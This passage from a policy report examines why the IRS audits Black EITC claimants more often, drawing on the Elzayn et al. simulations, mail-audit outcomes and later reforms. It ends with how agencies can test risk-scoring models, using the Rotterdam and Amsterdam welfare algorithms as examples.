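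Elzayn and colleagues also found that some entries add more to the gap than to the model's accuracy. Six of the 20 most important entries in their credit model differed sharply between races. When they retrained the model without those six, the gap was substantially smaller and the model performed about as well at the actual audit rate. They warn that removing the same entries from the IRS's own model might not have the same effect.

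### Whether unequal errors justify unequal audits

The most common objection to treating the gap as a problem is that it may simply reflect differences in compliance. The IRS says that pursuing people who break the rules is fair to honest taxpayers. If one group makes more errors, a selection system that works well will audit that group more, and equalizing audit rates would mean ignoring evidence.

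Black claimants are 1.6 times as likely as others to have wrongly claimed a dependant, so if the IRS audited only to find overclaimed credits, it would audit them more often even if it never made a mistake. The difference in error rates is probably real. Some research audits may overstate errors because people fail to reply or cannot find documents, but IRS officials told GAO they estimate that nonresponse inflates measured noncompliance to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and for others.

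But the objection does not justify a gap this large. With perfect knowledge of credit overclaims, the IRS would audit Black claimants at 1.9 times the rate of others, but it actually audits them at 2.9 times the rate. The difference comes from something other than the taxpayer errors the system is meant to find, most likely the uneven prediction errors.

It also assumes that credit errors are the right ones to count. If the IRS counted all underreporting and selected returns perfectly, it would audit Black claimants at less than half the rate of others. In response to an earlier GAO recommendation, the agency adopted a definition of fairness that includes selecting returns by the likelihood of errors "across all areas of potential noncompliance." Concentrating on refundable credits is hard to reconcile with that definition, at least for claimants who also have business income.

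Officials can still defend the focus on credits. Holding back a refund is easier than recovering money later, and an examiner can check a school record by mail more easily than a contractor's accounts. Hertz said the IRS was still studying whether it could target the largest understatements in pre-refund mail audits. He also said that avoiding audits of compliant people should remain the main aim, because low-income families may wait six to nine months for a refund while the IRS checks a valid claim. These arguments are about how the IRS should use its resources, and they are not settled by Black claimants making more errors of one kind.

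Only audits of randomly chosen returns can show whether the IRS's filters are right. The states where the IRS audited the highest share of EITC claims were not always the states with the most claims, and the Treasury's inspector general noted in 2021 that the filters had found more signs of noncompliance in the heavily audited states. But filters that wrongly flag some groups more often will also report more signs of noncompliance wherever those groups live.

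### From the 2023 working paper to the published article

Elzayn and colleagues have changed their explanation of the gap. In the abstract of their January 2023 working paper, they named three policies that tend to raise the audit rate of Black taxpayers: minimising the no-change rate, targeting wrongly claimed refundable credits, and limiting the share of complex EITC returns that the IRS can select. In the abstract of their 2025 article in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, they attribute the gap among claimants largely to the decision to prioritise refundable credits.

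The published version gives reasons for playing down the other two. To test the effect of pursuing a low no-change rate, the researchers trained models to predict whether an audit would find an error of at least $100, instead of how many dollars it would find. This moved audits towards Black claimants when the models predicted total underreporting, but away from them when the models predicted credit overclaims. Because the IRS targets credits, pursuing a low no-change rate probably does not explain the gap. Predicting whether there was an error instead of its size did have a large effect on how audits fell across income groups.

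The limit on complex returns has a clearer but modest effect. Audits of business income take examiners longer, so the IRS can do only so many. When the researchers held the share of audits going to returns with substantial business income at its actual level, selection by total underreporting reached more Black claimants than it had without that limit. It still reached fewer than selection by credits or the IRS's actual audits did.

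According to the 2023 abstract, maximising the detection of underreported taxes would not lead the IRS to audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. The published article's abstract limits this claim to Black EITC claimants, the group that the simulations tested.

### Limits of the public evidence

The IRS showed members of the research team how it selects returns, but it does not allow them to publish which characteristics make an audit more likely, or how it builds the measure of risk for children. It fears taxpayers would use the information to avoid audits. Elzayn and colleagues therefore had to use their own model to explain the gap publicly, and they left a fuller examination of the real model to the IRS.

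Their model comes within about 0.2 points of the actual gap among EITC claimants. The remainder could come from the sex-based scores, the age of the real scoring model, the weekly targets or other features the IRS keeps secret, and some of it may be chance. The close match does not prove that the two systems produce their gaps in the same way. According to GAO, IRS researchers have also named incomplete data on children and outdated models as possible causes, which agrees with the simulations, but their findings were still preliminary in 2024.

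Only someone with access to the real system could properly separate these causes. They would remove one part at a time, such as the scores that differ by sex, and rerun the selection on the same year's returns. This test would be easiest on the old scoring model, whose audits have mostly closed, but the results might not apply to the model that replaced it.

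## Counting what an audit costs the person audited

Even if the IRS audited every group at the same rate, its audits would cost some groups more than others. Suppose it audits 100 people from each of two groups of equal size, and all 200 are entitled to an Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) of $3,500. If 20 people in the first group and 50 in the second never reply, the IRS denies their credits, and the first group loses $70,000 while the second loses $175,000.

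Real groups differ even more in how often they reply, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025). The Advocate heads an independent office within the IRS that helps taxpayers who have problems with the agency.

| Individual audits closed in fiscal 2025 | Income under $50,000 | $50,000 to $10 million | $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conducted by mail | 94.3% | 80.8% | 9.4% |
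| Taxpayer failed to respond | 64.3% | 23.5% | 0.4% |
| Taxpayer agreed to the change | 10.2% | 34.2% | 43.4% |
| No change to the return | 2.9% | 17.7% | 38.3% |
| Average time to completion | 228 days | 271 days | 544 days |
| Examiner's time on a mail audit | 1.2 hours | 2.9 hours | 6.2 hours |

Audits of the richest people last longer, but those people nearly always reply, and well over a third of them end up owing nothing more. The IRS is also unlikely to hold a large part of their yearly income during the audit.

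### From the letter to the disallowance

A hypothetical father earns $17,000 in a warehouse and claims his eight-year-old daughter. He never married her mother, and the birth record that the IRS uses has no Social Security number for him. He expects a refund of $5,700, including an EITC of $3,500. These amounts are close to the averages for flagged wage earners in Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023), *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners*, a separate study from Guyton's on evasion by the rich.

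Like most audits of EITC claimants, his takes place by mail and begins before the IRS pays the refund. He files in mid-February. The first letter usually goes out four to eight weeks after filing, so it reaches him in late March. It tells him that the IRS is auditing his return and holding his refund until the case closes, and gives him 30 days to send documents.

He has to prove that the girl is his daughter and that she lived with him for more than half the year. A birth certificate would settle the first point, but hers doesn't name him. School records could settle the second, but her mother enrolled her, so the school has the mother's address. According to TIGTA, the IRS has worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers, but most of the progress has been on mothers' numbers.

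If he phones, he may have to explain his case more than once. MacNabb (2012), in *Study of Tax Court Cases In Which the IRS Conceded the Taxpayer*, notes that the letter names no employee responsible for the case and that each call goes to the next available examiner. Guyton and colleagues see an advantage in this, since he doesn't have to wait for one particular person. But in fiscal 2025 IRS employees answered only 29 percent of all calls to the agency, on any subject.

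If he sends documents that fall short, the IRS writes again to say what else it needs. If it still doesn't accept the claim, it sends a report proposing to deny the credit. He can sign the report, send more evidence or do nothing. If he does nothing, a formal notice gives him 90 days to petition the US Tax Court. If he had never replied, the process would have taken about six months and several letters. An audit of average length for his income would end in early November.

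A denial also makes the next claim harder. The taxpayer must attach a form stating that he qualifies, and some tax software cannot file that form electronically. The IRS can also ban him from the credit for two years if it decides he recklessly disregarded the rules, or for ten years in more serious cases.

### How mail audits end

Guyton and colleagues counted the outcomes of about 1.27 million EITC mail audits of returns flagged from 2008 to 2015.

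| Outcome | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Letter undeliverable, credit denied | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| No reply, credit denied | 46.8% | 43.8% |
| Some reply, credit denied without a signed agreement | 21.7% | 20.6% |
| Credit denied, taxpayer signed the agreement | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Credit allowed in full | 6.2% | 7.3% |
| Other | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The IRS denied the whole credit in more than nine in ten audits, but the taxpayer agreed in writing with the decision in only about one in seven. In the first three outcomes, which cover roughly three-quarters of audits, it is unclear whether the person qualified. People who don't sign face no penalty, so a missing signature is weak evidence that they disagreed.

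Women, people who had claimed the credit the year before and people whose employers had confirmed their wages were somewhat more likely to keep the credit, or at least to reply to the audit, though not all of these patterns held for both self-employed people and wage earners. Unmarried men, the claimants most likely to be audited, may therefore also be less likely to keep the credit after an audit.

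IRS officials told GAO that, from fiscal year 2017 to 2022, between 25 and 36 percent of audits selected by the Dependent Database closed because the taxpayer didn't respond. The Advocate's non-reply figure for people with incomes under $50,000 was 47.2 percent in 2023, 53.7 percent in 2024 and 64.3 percent in 2025. The two sources cover different audits and may define non-reply differently, so the Advocate's three-year trend is more informative than a comparison between them.

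### Claimants who were right

MacNabb, a lawyer working for the National Taxpayer Advocate, examined a random sample of 256 Tax Court cases in which the IRS had denied the EITC and then conceded the whole credit without a trial. The average claimant had an income of $17,024 and was owed a credit of $3,479. For more than half of the claimants, the credit was worth over a quarter of their income. In 99 cases, claimants waited almost a year and a half on average for the refund. The IRS paid interest in 90 cases, about $200 each.

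Most of these people had tried to settle the matter earlier. In 162 cases they phoned the IRS before going to court, five times on average. In 201 cases they eventually sent documents that an appeals officer or IRS lawyer accepted, but in 136 of those cases they did so only after petitioning the court. In 83 of the 136, they had already spoken to an examiner. MacNabb concludes that examiners had not explained clearly what the claimants needed to send.

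In 50 cases the examiner had rejected documents that a more senior employee later accepted, and the IRS's manual usually listed that kind of document as acceptable. In 13 cases the examiner had misapplied the law.

The sample contains only cases the taxpayer won, so it cannot show how often examiners are wrong. MacNabb drew it from 734 such cases, at a time when the IRS audited about half a million EITC returns a year. But people who petition a court are probably better informed or more persistent than most claimants, and even they struggled to prove valid claims by mail. Others with equally good claims may have given up.

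### Claims, filing and work after an audit

Guyton and colleagues also studied what people did after an audit. They relied on chance in the selection process. For example, the number of returns arriving varies during the filing season, so the IRS may audit one return and pass over another with a similar risk score. They compared about 510,000 audited people with about 981,000 whom the system had flagged but the IRS had not audited. All had filed as single or head of household, and all the audits came before the refund.

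To make the two groups comparable, the researchers estimated each return's chance of audit, p, and weighted audited returns by 1/p and unaudited ones by 1/(1 − p). An audited return with a 25 percent chance of audit counts four times, and an unaudited one with the same chance counts 1.33 times. They then measured how far the difference between the groups had moved from its average over the four years before the audit.

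| Change caused by the audit | Self-employed, after 1 year | Self-employed, after 4 years | Wage earners, after 1 year | Wage earners, after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims the EITC | −30.5 points | −9.5 | −29.3 | −13.3 |
| Files a tax return | −22.2 points | −7.2 | −14.7 | −9.6 |
| Tax refund | −$1,682 | −$560 | −$1,829 | −$820 |
| Child claimed by a different taxpayer | +8.1 points | +0.9 | +7.2 | +1.9 |
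| Child claimed by nobody | +13.2 points | +2.8 | +9.5 | +2.0 |
| Has wages confirmed by an employer | −1.0 points | −0.5 | −2.1 | −1.5 |

A year after selection, about 65 percent of the unaudited people claimed the credit, and an audit cut that share by almost half. The effect fades mostly because unaudited people also stop claiming, for instance when their children grow up, and not because audited people start claiming again. Over seven years, the lost refunds add up to about $5,200 for the self-employed and $7,000 for wage earners, more than the average credit at stake in the audit.

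This would be a success if those people had no right to the credit. The abstract of the 2018 version of *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* reports that most of the fall appeared to be in claims that the IRS might have flagged again. Some children also moved to another taxpayer's return, perhaps that of the parent with the better claim. But other children no longer appeared on any return, and people at every wage level became less likely to file. Some probably gave up refunds of tax their employers had withheld.

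People whose audit letters never reached them cut back their claims nearly as much as people who received a letter and didn't reply. They may have reacted more to the missing refund than to the IRS's letter. If people learn only that the refund didn't come, the audit is unlikely to help them claim correctly next time.

The effect on people who proved their claims is less certain. In the matched sample, their use of the credit fell by 9 points among the self-employed and 7 points among wage earners, which Guyton and colleagues interpret as a sign that being audited may itself discourage people from claiming. But in the full set of audits, it fell by 2 points among the self-employed and rose by 5 among wage earners. The evidence that audits deter eligible claimants is weak because neither comparison adjusts for how people who can prove a claim differ from others.

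There is also little sign that audits made people work less. The share with wages confirmed by an employer fell by only 1 or 2 percentage points in the first year. Guyton and colleagues call this fall significant, but the margins of error in their table include zero. The share reporting wages on a tax return fell much further, by 14 points among wage earners. Much of that drop came from people who stopped filing, and some may have come from people who stopped reporting wages they had never earned.

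### Default audits and the no-change rate

The IRS's main measure of its selection system, the no-change rate, counts audits that end by default as successes. Suppose the agency closes 100 audits, of which 20 end with no change, 50 end by default and 30 confirm an error. The official no-change rate is 20 percent. Without the defaults, it is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent.

The true share of accurate returns could be anywhere from 20 percent, if all 50 people who defaulted had made errors, to 70 percent, if none had. The 40 percent figure is right only if people who defaulted were as likely to have filed accurate returns as everyone else.

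GAO was concerned that the measure could influence who gets audited next. The planning tool bases its forecasts on past no-change and default rates. If returns of one kind have often ended in default, the tool will predict few no-change audits among them, so they will look like good choices for audit.

Suppose the IRS audits 100 returns of type X, with the results above, and 100 of type Y.

| | Type X | Type Y |
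|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 30 |
| Default | 50 | 10 |
| Confirmed error | 30 | 60 |
| No-change rate, defaults counted | 20% | 30% |
| No-change rate, defaults left out | 40% | 33% |

Type X looks better on the official measure, although audits of type Y confirm twice as many errors. If the IRS moves 30 audits from Y to X the next year and nothing else changes, its overall no-change rate improves from 25 to 23.5 percent, so it would appear to be choosing audits better. But defaults rise from 60 to 72, and confirmed errors fall from 90 to 81.

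Because Black taxpayers reply to IRS letters less often, type X returns could come disproportionately from them. If so, the shift would raise their audit rate without any evidence that they made more errors. Setting the tool to maximise dollars, as planners have done, may not prevent this, because an audit that ends by default before the refund is paid lets the IRS keep the whole credit and takes little staff time.

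GAO wrote that the IRS could be selecting returns in this way, but did not measure whether it was. Guyton and colleagues offer some evidence against a strong effect. In their matched sample, non-reply was about as common among audited returns with a high predicted chance of audit as among those with a low one. However, the sample excludes the returns with the highest scores and ends with 2015.

The no-change rate for people with incomes under $50,000 fell from 11.6 percent in fiscal 2023 to 2.9 percent in fiscal 2025. The National Taxpayer Advocate warns that the IRS must make sure the drop comes from better selection, not from selecting people who are unlikely to respond.

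A rough calculation suggests that non-reply explains a little under half of the fall. If everyone whose audit ended without a change had replied, 22 percent of those who replied in 2023 had no change to their returns. At that rate, the rise in non-reply alone would have lowered the overall no-change rate to about 7.8 percent. The rest of the fall may come from better selection, since the IRS introduced a new scoring model in 2024, or from examiners accepting less of the proof they were sent. Examiners' average time on a mail audit in this income group fell from 1.5 hours to 1.2.

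The IRS told GAO in January 2025 that it planned to review no-change rates with and without defaults that June.

### What a missing reply can show

Audits also stop payments that the law doesn't allow. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* gives an EITC improper payment rate of 24 percent in 2020 and 32 percent in 2022. Some of that money went to people who made honest mistakes, but they still had no right to it.

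The direct savings are modest by comparison. The IRS did about 350,000 EITC mail audits in fiscal 2017. If it denied the whole credit in 92 percent of them, at an average of $3,500 to $4,200, it stopped $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion in payments, including any credits it wrongly denied. If a quarter of the credit's cost were paid improperly, that would be about $16 billion a year. Deterrence may add to the savings, but people with the highest estimated chance of audit were the most likely to keep claiming the credit after an audit.

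Not replying to an audit is some evidence that the claim was wrong. A credit of $3,500 is more than two months' pay for someone earning $17,000, so an eligible person has a strong reason to reply. Fewer than half of the flagged wage earners had any wages confirmed by an employer. After audits, the largest falls in reported wages came between $10,000 and $20,000, roughly where the credit is highest, as one would expect if some people had invented wages to get it. IRS officials told GAO that past research did not indicate that many of the people who didn't reply were eligible.

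But those officials acknowledged that some people who don't reply are probably eligible. About one letter in eight never arrived. Guyton and colleagues cite earlier work by the Advocate's office, which found that many people under mail audit may not know it, may not understand which documents to send, or may need someone to represent them. Taxpayers have a right to seek help from a low-income taxpayer clinic, but they are unlikely to do so if they don't realise they are being audited.

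MacNabb cites a 2004 study of people who asked the IRS to look again at a denied EITC claim. When staff communicated better, 40 percent of those working with examiners recovered some or all of the credit, as did 45 percent of those working with the Advocate's office. People who ask for a second look probably have stronger claims than those who never reply, so these rates cannot be applied to everyone who stays silent. To learn how many silent claimants are eligible, the IRS could have staff contact a random sample of them in person and help them gather proof.

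## Changing what the model looks for

In May 2023 Danny Werfel, then the IRS commissioner, acknowledged racial disparities in how the agency chose Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) returns for audit. That September he wrote to members of Congress that the disparities were unintended and committed the agency to studying their causes. According to TIGTA, he also promised fewer mail audits of refundable credits, more outreach, new selection methods and more work against dishonest tax preparers. He wrote that early tests suggested the new methods would bring a better return on each audit and a smaller racial gap.

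The IRS could also send people notices instead of auditing them, or look for a different kind of error. Changing the kind of error costs the most, but in Elzayn and colleagues' simulations it was enough to reverse the gap among claimants.

### Auditing fewer EITC claimants

As a first step, the IRS's Taxpayer Services Division, which handles most audits of refundable credits, started 53 percent fewer EITC audits in fiscal 2024 than the year before.

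| Taxpayer Services Division | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| EITC audits started | 183,607 | 86,521 |
| Other audits started | 64,526 | 160,107 |
| All audits started | 248,133 | 246,628 |
| Staff planned for EITC audits (full-time equivalents) | 926 | 380 |
| Staff planned for other audits | 261 | 743 |

The division as a whole did almost as many audits as before. It moved them to returns it had picked for other reasons, and nearly all the audits it planned that year were still of people with incomes below $400,000.

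The 2014 audit rates give a rough idea of the effect on the racial gap. If the IRS had audited every group of EITC claimants half as often, the overall gap would have fallen from 0.81 percentage points to about 0.4. The result is much the same if the IRS moves those audits to people who don't claim the credit, in the racial proportions in which it already audits them. But among claimants, it would still audit Black taxpayers at 2.9 times the rate of others, because a cut doesn't change which claimants rank highest. The real effect also depends on who received the other 160,107 audits, which TIGTA did not break down by race. If many of them were about other credits for children, they could have restored part of the gap.

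Lighter enforcement may also let more money go to people who don't qualify. Cohn (2026, *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*) reports that the improper payment rate for refundable credits rose from 21.9 percent in 2024 to 26.5 percent in 2025, when improper payments totaled about $28.1 billion.

The cut in EITC audits can explain only a small part of that rise. The division started about 97,000 fewer audits. If it had denied the credit in 92 percent of those, at the average amounts of earlier years, it would have stopped $310 million to $375 million in credits. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues found that people also claimed about $1,700 to $1,800 less in refunds the year after an audit, which brings the total to around $500 million. A rise of 4.6 percentage points is worth about $4.9 billion at the 2025 level of payments. So the missing audits account for about a tenth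 of the increase, even if the 2025 estimate fully reflects the cut, and some of the credits they would have stopped were valid.

Audits were never likely to lower the rate much. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Treasury says the rate will stay above 10 percent unless the government restructures the credits, which would take legislation.

### What a different target would cost

Elzayn and colleagues calculated that auditing an EITC return with more than $25,000 in gross business receipts cost the IRS $369.70 in examiners' pay, compared with $23.09 for any other EITC return. Ranking claimants by predicted total underreporting, instead of predicted credit overclaims, would raise these business returns from 3 percent to 93 percent of those audited. Examination costs would rise nearly tenfold, but the audits would find extra underreporting worth much more than the added cost.

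The IRS could also switch only some of its audits, and Elzayn and colleagues recommend that it reorient selection at least in part. The first and last rows of the table below use their simulated results. The middle rows are weighted averages of those two, so they assume that the credit audits the IRS drops are like the ones it keeps.

| Share of EITC audits chosen by total underreporting | Racial gap among claimants, in points | Examiners' pay per audit | Underreporting found per audit |
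|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.75 | $33 | $5,952 |
| 20% | 1.15 | $96 | $6,800 |
| 58% | 0 | $214 | $8,400 |
| All | −1.26 | $345 | $10,164 |

Switching a fifth of the audits would remove about a third of the gap and nearly triple the pay bill. Removing the whole gap would mean switching well over half of the audits and multiplying the pay bill by more than six.

A full switch costs about $312 more in pay per audit and finds about $4,200 more. If overhead grows in the proportions that Boning and colleagues found for mail and in-person audits, the extra cost is nearer $1,570, and each extra dollar still brings in about $2.70. Elzayn and colleagues estimated the money found from research audits, which cover nearly the whole return, but estimated costs from ordinary audits, which cover less. Their results were similar when they used the longer hours of research audits instead.

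All this assumes that the IRS gets the extra money. If it had only the $3,350 in pay that 100 audits chosen for credit errors would cost, it could do about ten audits chosen for total underreporting instead. The 100 audits find about $595,000, so the ten would have to find around $61,000 each to match. The ten highest-ranked returns would probably beat the $10,164 average, but not by that much. In Black and colleagues' simulations, a fixed budget shifted audits toward low earners for the same reason. Elzayn and colleagues report that their overall pattern holds when selection allows for the higher cost of business audits, but they too expect that the IRS would have to audit fewer EITC claimants, at least at first.

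They are wary of letting cost decide who gets audited, because the cheapest audits are those in which the claimant never replies. An agency that ranks returns by money found per dollar spent would appear to do best by auditing people who are unlikely to reply.

Mail audits might lower the cost of auditing business returns. In August 2024 the IRS began a pilot that uses a machine learning model to review claims for the EITC and other refundable credits from people who also report business expenses. The model selects returns whose expenses look wrong, and examiners check those returns by mail after the refund has gone out. The IRS is using the pilot to explore Elzayn and colleagues' finding about complex returns, and it thinks that giving priority to larger businesses may reduce the share of Black taxpayers among those it could audit.

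The pilot covers only part of the problem. A self-employed driver can mail in receipts for fuel and repairs, but the IRS can't ask for documents about cash it doesn't know the driver earned. Elzayn and colleagues also consider claimed deductions better suited to mail audits than unreported income. A mail audit would catch the contractor in the earlier example, who hides $90,000 of profit, only if he had hidden it by inflating his expenses. If self-employed people ignore or never receive the letters, as many EITC claimants do, the IRS will disallow their genuine expenses by default too.

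### Better data and a new score

The IRS has filled in many of the parents' Social Security numbers missing from its birth records, mostly mothers'. That probably did little to narrow the gap between Black and non-Black claimants, because the large racial difference was in fathers' numbers, which TIGTA says are still often missing. Some of these may be impossible to fill in because the birth certificate never named the father.

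The IRS began using the new scoring model on returns it processed in 2024. The model runs inside the Dependent Database, so the same rules still flag returns before the model scores them. The IRS also planned a second pilot to test a machine learning model of eligibility for refundable credits, which would replace the rules, the filters and the checks on relationship and residence. That would presumably also retire the risk scores from 2001 that differ by sex. The IRS expected to start this pilot in fiscal 2025 and to have results about a year later, again from audits done after the refund.

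Both models have the same target as the old one, which limits how much they can change the gap. Even if the IRS had known exactly who overclaimed credits, the gap among claimants would still have been 1.08 points, 55 percent of the actual gap in 2014. A better score can remove the part caused by uneven prediction errors, which could be close to half if Elzayn and colleagues are right about those errors. Shrinking the gap further would require a different target, fewer audits or different errors on the returns.

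The Bipartisan Policy Center recommends that selection algorithms avoid factors highly associated with race. This is hard to do for the EITC because the credit depends by law on marriage and children, and both differ between races. A model that ignored them would have difficulty finding invalid claims. Elzayn and colleagues removed only the entries that added more to the gap than to accuracy, which looks like a better approach.

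### Notices and tax preparers

For some doubtful returns, the IRS already sends a "soft notice" instead of opening an audit. The notice points out a possible problem and leaves the taxpayer to correct it. The IRS does this in some cases where more than one person claims the same dependant. A notice costs little, and the taxpayer doesn't have to prove anything while a refund is on hold.

A notice may not change much, though, because it doesn't hold back the refund. In the study by Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, the missing refund seemed to affect people's later claims more than the letter did. Someone who invented a child can ignore a notice, but a father who misunderstood the residence rule might heed it, and for him it would be far kinder than an audit. To affect the racial gap, the IRS would have to use notices for more than duplicate claims, which account for very little of the gap.

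Dishonest preparers are a better target for early intervention, since Hertz found that the racial gap was about a fifth smaller without the returns they prepared. The Taxpayer Services Division's action plan includes getting preparers to comply when they file. One visit to a preparer could correct hundreds of returns before anybody loses a refund. Auditing the clients instead makes each of them answer for the preparer's work.

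### Setting a goal

In its May 2025 report, TIGTA found that the IRS had begun several changes without setting a goal for reducing audit disparities by race or any other attribute. IRS managers said they would compare future results with the disparities already reported by Elzayn and colleagues and by the agency's own researchers. They planned to wait until most audits had closed, then estimate the race of the people audited and look at the dollars assessed, the revenue protected and the no-change rate. TIGTA recommended that the IRS define its measures and monitor them, and the agency agreed to track the demographics of audit selection each year.

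The IRS needs to report both the percentage-point gap and the ratio between Black and non-Black claimants' audit rates. If it reported only the gap, it could halve EITC audits and announce success without correcting anything in its selection system. Reporting only the ratio would hide the relief for the many people who were no longer audited.

IRS officials also told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar audit risk, whatever their demographic characteristics. This could be another goal. TIGTA thought it was unclear how the IRS would measure noncompliance by race among EITC claimants, but Elzayn and colleagues had already measured it by combining random research audits with estimates of race. One of them, Hertz, works at the IRS, so the agency has both the data and the method.

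By then the politics had changed. Werfel left office in January 2025, and President Trump revoked Biden's 2021 equity order the same day and told agencies to end their equity programmes. In April Trump ordered the government to move away, as far as possible, from legal liability based on unequal outcomes alone. The orders don't forbid the IRS to estimate the race of the people it audits, but they removed the instruction that had started the work. The IRS promised TIGTA that it would monitor demographics in a way "consistent with law and regulation", which leaves it room to do very little.

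A 1998 law still provides another basis for the monitoring. It requires the IRS to evaluate all its employees each year on the fair and equitable treatment of taxpayers. In a report issued nearly four months after Trump's first orders, TIGTA treated racial disparities in audit selection as a breach of that standard. A law is harder to drop than an executive order, but this one sets no measure or deadline for the monitoring.

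The IRS expected preliminary results from the business-expense pilot in June 2025, and the timetable for the eligibility pilot suggested results in 2026. To judge either pilot, an outsider would need the audit rate by estimated race, the money found and the share of audits that ended by default. Official attention has since moved to revenue and staffing. The inspector general's 2026 review of enforcement, as Taxgirl describes it, breaks down new audits by income and by whether the taxpayer is an individual or a partnership, but not by race.

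### Fewer examiners and an "AI-first" agency

Werfel's plan relied on moving staff from EITC claims to richer taxpayers and more complex returns. A 2022 Treasury directive with the same purpose barred the IRS from using its Inflation Reduction Act money to raise audit rates for small businesses and for households earning less than $400,000. The agency used tax year 2018 as the baseline. The table's planned numbers come from TIGTA's *High-Income Individual Examinations Increased in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), and its actual numbers come from Taxgirl.

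| Individual audits started | Income above $400,000 | $400,000 or less | Share above $400,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average, 2019 to 2023 | 29,466 | 452,051 | 6% |
| Plan for fiscal 2024 | 70,812 | 354,792 | 17% |
| Actual, fiscal 2024 | about 58,000 | about 329,000 | 15% |
| Actual, fiscal 2025 | about 43,000 | about 264,000 | 14% |

By this measure, most of the shift remained after the staff cuts. The IRS started far fewer audits in 2025, but high earners still received more than twice their earlier share. The directive now restricts little, because the enforcement money it covered ran out at the end of 2025.

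Complex audits have declined more. The extra tax that examiners proposed after field audits fell from $24.1 billion in fiscal 2023 to $19.1 billion in fiscal 2025, while the amount from mail audits rose from $6 billion to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2025. The IRS started 6,709 audits of partnerships in fiscal 2023 and 1,589 in fiscal 2025, a fall of 76 percent. Part of the drop came before the layoffs and resulted from a reorganisation and delays in training. The division for small businesses and the self-employed opened no new audits for half of 2025, and it would be the likely source of examiners able to check the accounts of a contractor claiming the EITC.

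The most serious practical objection to targeting total underreporting is that the IRS may lack the experienced auditors to do it. According to IBJ's *IRS lost 31% of tax auditors in DOGE downsizing, watchdog finds*, the cuts targeted recent hires and so fell disproportionately on auditors. Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*, quotes the inspector general as finding that the cuts also "resulted in the departure of many experienced employees." The agency has since made more than 4,000 hires, and its headcount has hardly changed, as Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. New people can learn to check a school record fairly quickly, but learning to work out what a cash business really earned takes much longer.

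Officials hope technology will make up for the missing staff. The IRS says that artificial intelligence is helping it identify noncompliance more accurately and freeing skilled staff for "higher-value work". The Accountant reports that officials believe it will let the agency investigate with fewer people, but have released no comprehensive public plan.

A better model can pick the right contractor to audit, but most of the $369.70 pays for the examiner's time after that selection. Unless the new tools also shorten the audit, for instance by sorting bank records, the IRS will still have to choose between one business audit and about sixteen credit audits. Enforcement spending is estimated at $5.1 billion in fiscal 2026, 29 percent below the year before, so the agency has a strong temptation to choose the credit audits. If managers use a more accurate model to get the most money per staff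 hour, it could send the agency back to low-income claimants faster than the old system did.

Hood (2026) reports in *IRS audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits already fall mostly on these two groups. The IRS also has hundreds of AI applications and has not checked all of them for risk, according to Cohn (2026) in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*.

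## Testing a risk-scoring model before and after it is used

An agency such as the IRS has to test a new model before launch and keep testing it afterwards, because nobody can tell from the model's design whether it will find more errors than the old one or which groups it will burden.

Two Dutch cities, Rotterdam and Amsterdam, have let outsiders see how such tests can go by sharing their welfare models with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Rotterdam used a machine learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose welfare recipients for investigation. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out doubtful welfare applications, tested it far more thoroughly, and gave it up in 2023 after a live trial. Outside access to such models is rare, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there are few independent evaluations of systems that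 governments use.

Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

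### Writing down the target

Testing starts with a written statement of what the model predicts (its target) and why, since the agency will measure every later result against it. The agency can't justify a racial gap that results from the target unless it can justify the target itself. In Elzayn and colleagues' simulations, changing the target was enough to reverse the racial gap among EITC claimants.

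The target fails if people can't apply it consistently. Smart Check predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", and Amsterdam admitted that its staff had some room for interpretation in applying that label. Rotterdam's "fraud" label covered both deliberate and accidental rule-breaking, so someone who forgot to report a new flatmate could get the same label as someone who cheated on purpose.

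One check is to give the same cases to two reviewers and see how often they disagree. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), IRS managers saw that different employees screening the same pool of returns for issues to audit reached different results. A model trained on such judgements learns the reviewers' habits as well as the taxpayers' errors.

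Amsterdam did better with its broader aims, because each could be tested. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. In the end, it failed to meet several of these aims.

### Random cases and the danger of past audits

Next, the agency needs to fully audit a random sample of cases. Past audits are a poor substitute because they cover only people whom the old method chose. The agency can see how much this matters by comparing the past audits with the random sample. It should worry if the error rates differ widely or if some group barely appears in the past audits.

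Rotterdam's data failed on both counts. About half of the people in its training data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent of those the city investigated at random, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it*. A representative training set would have included about 880 people under 27, but this one had 52. Age was still the model's most important input by far, and younger people got higher scores.

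Past selection can also make groups look different when they aren't. Suppose that 20 percent of men and 20 percent of women on welfare have broken a rule, and that a city has investigated 500 of each. Anonymous tips are right 40 percent of the time, and checks on whole neighbourhoods find a violation 20 percent of the time. If tips led to 300 of the women's cases and 100 of the men's, and neighbourhood checks led to the rest, the investigators will have caught 160 women and 120 men. A model trained on these cases will estimate that women are a third more likely to break the rules. It will then select more women for investigation, and their cases will become part of the next year's training data.

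Rotterdam faced this risk because its training data mixed tips, checks on particular groups, the model's earlier selections and a random draw. Default audits add another problem, because a model trained on past mail audits would partly learn to find people who don't answer letters.

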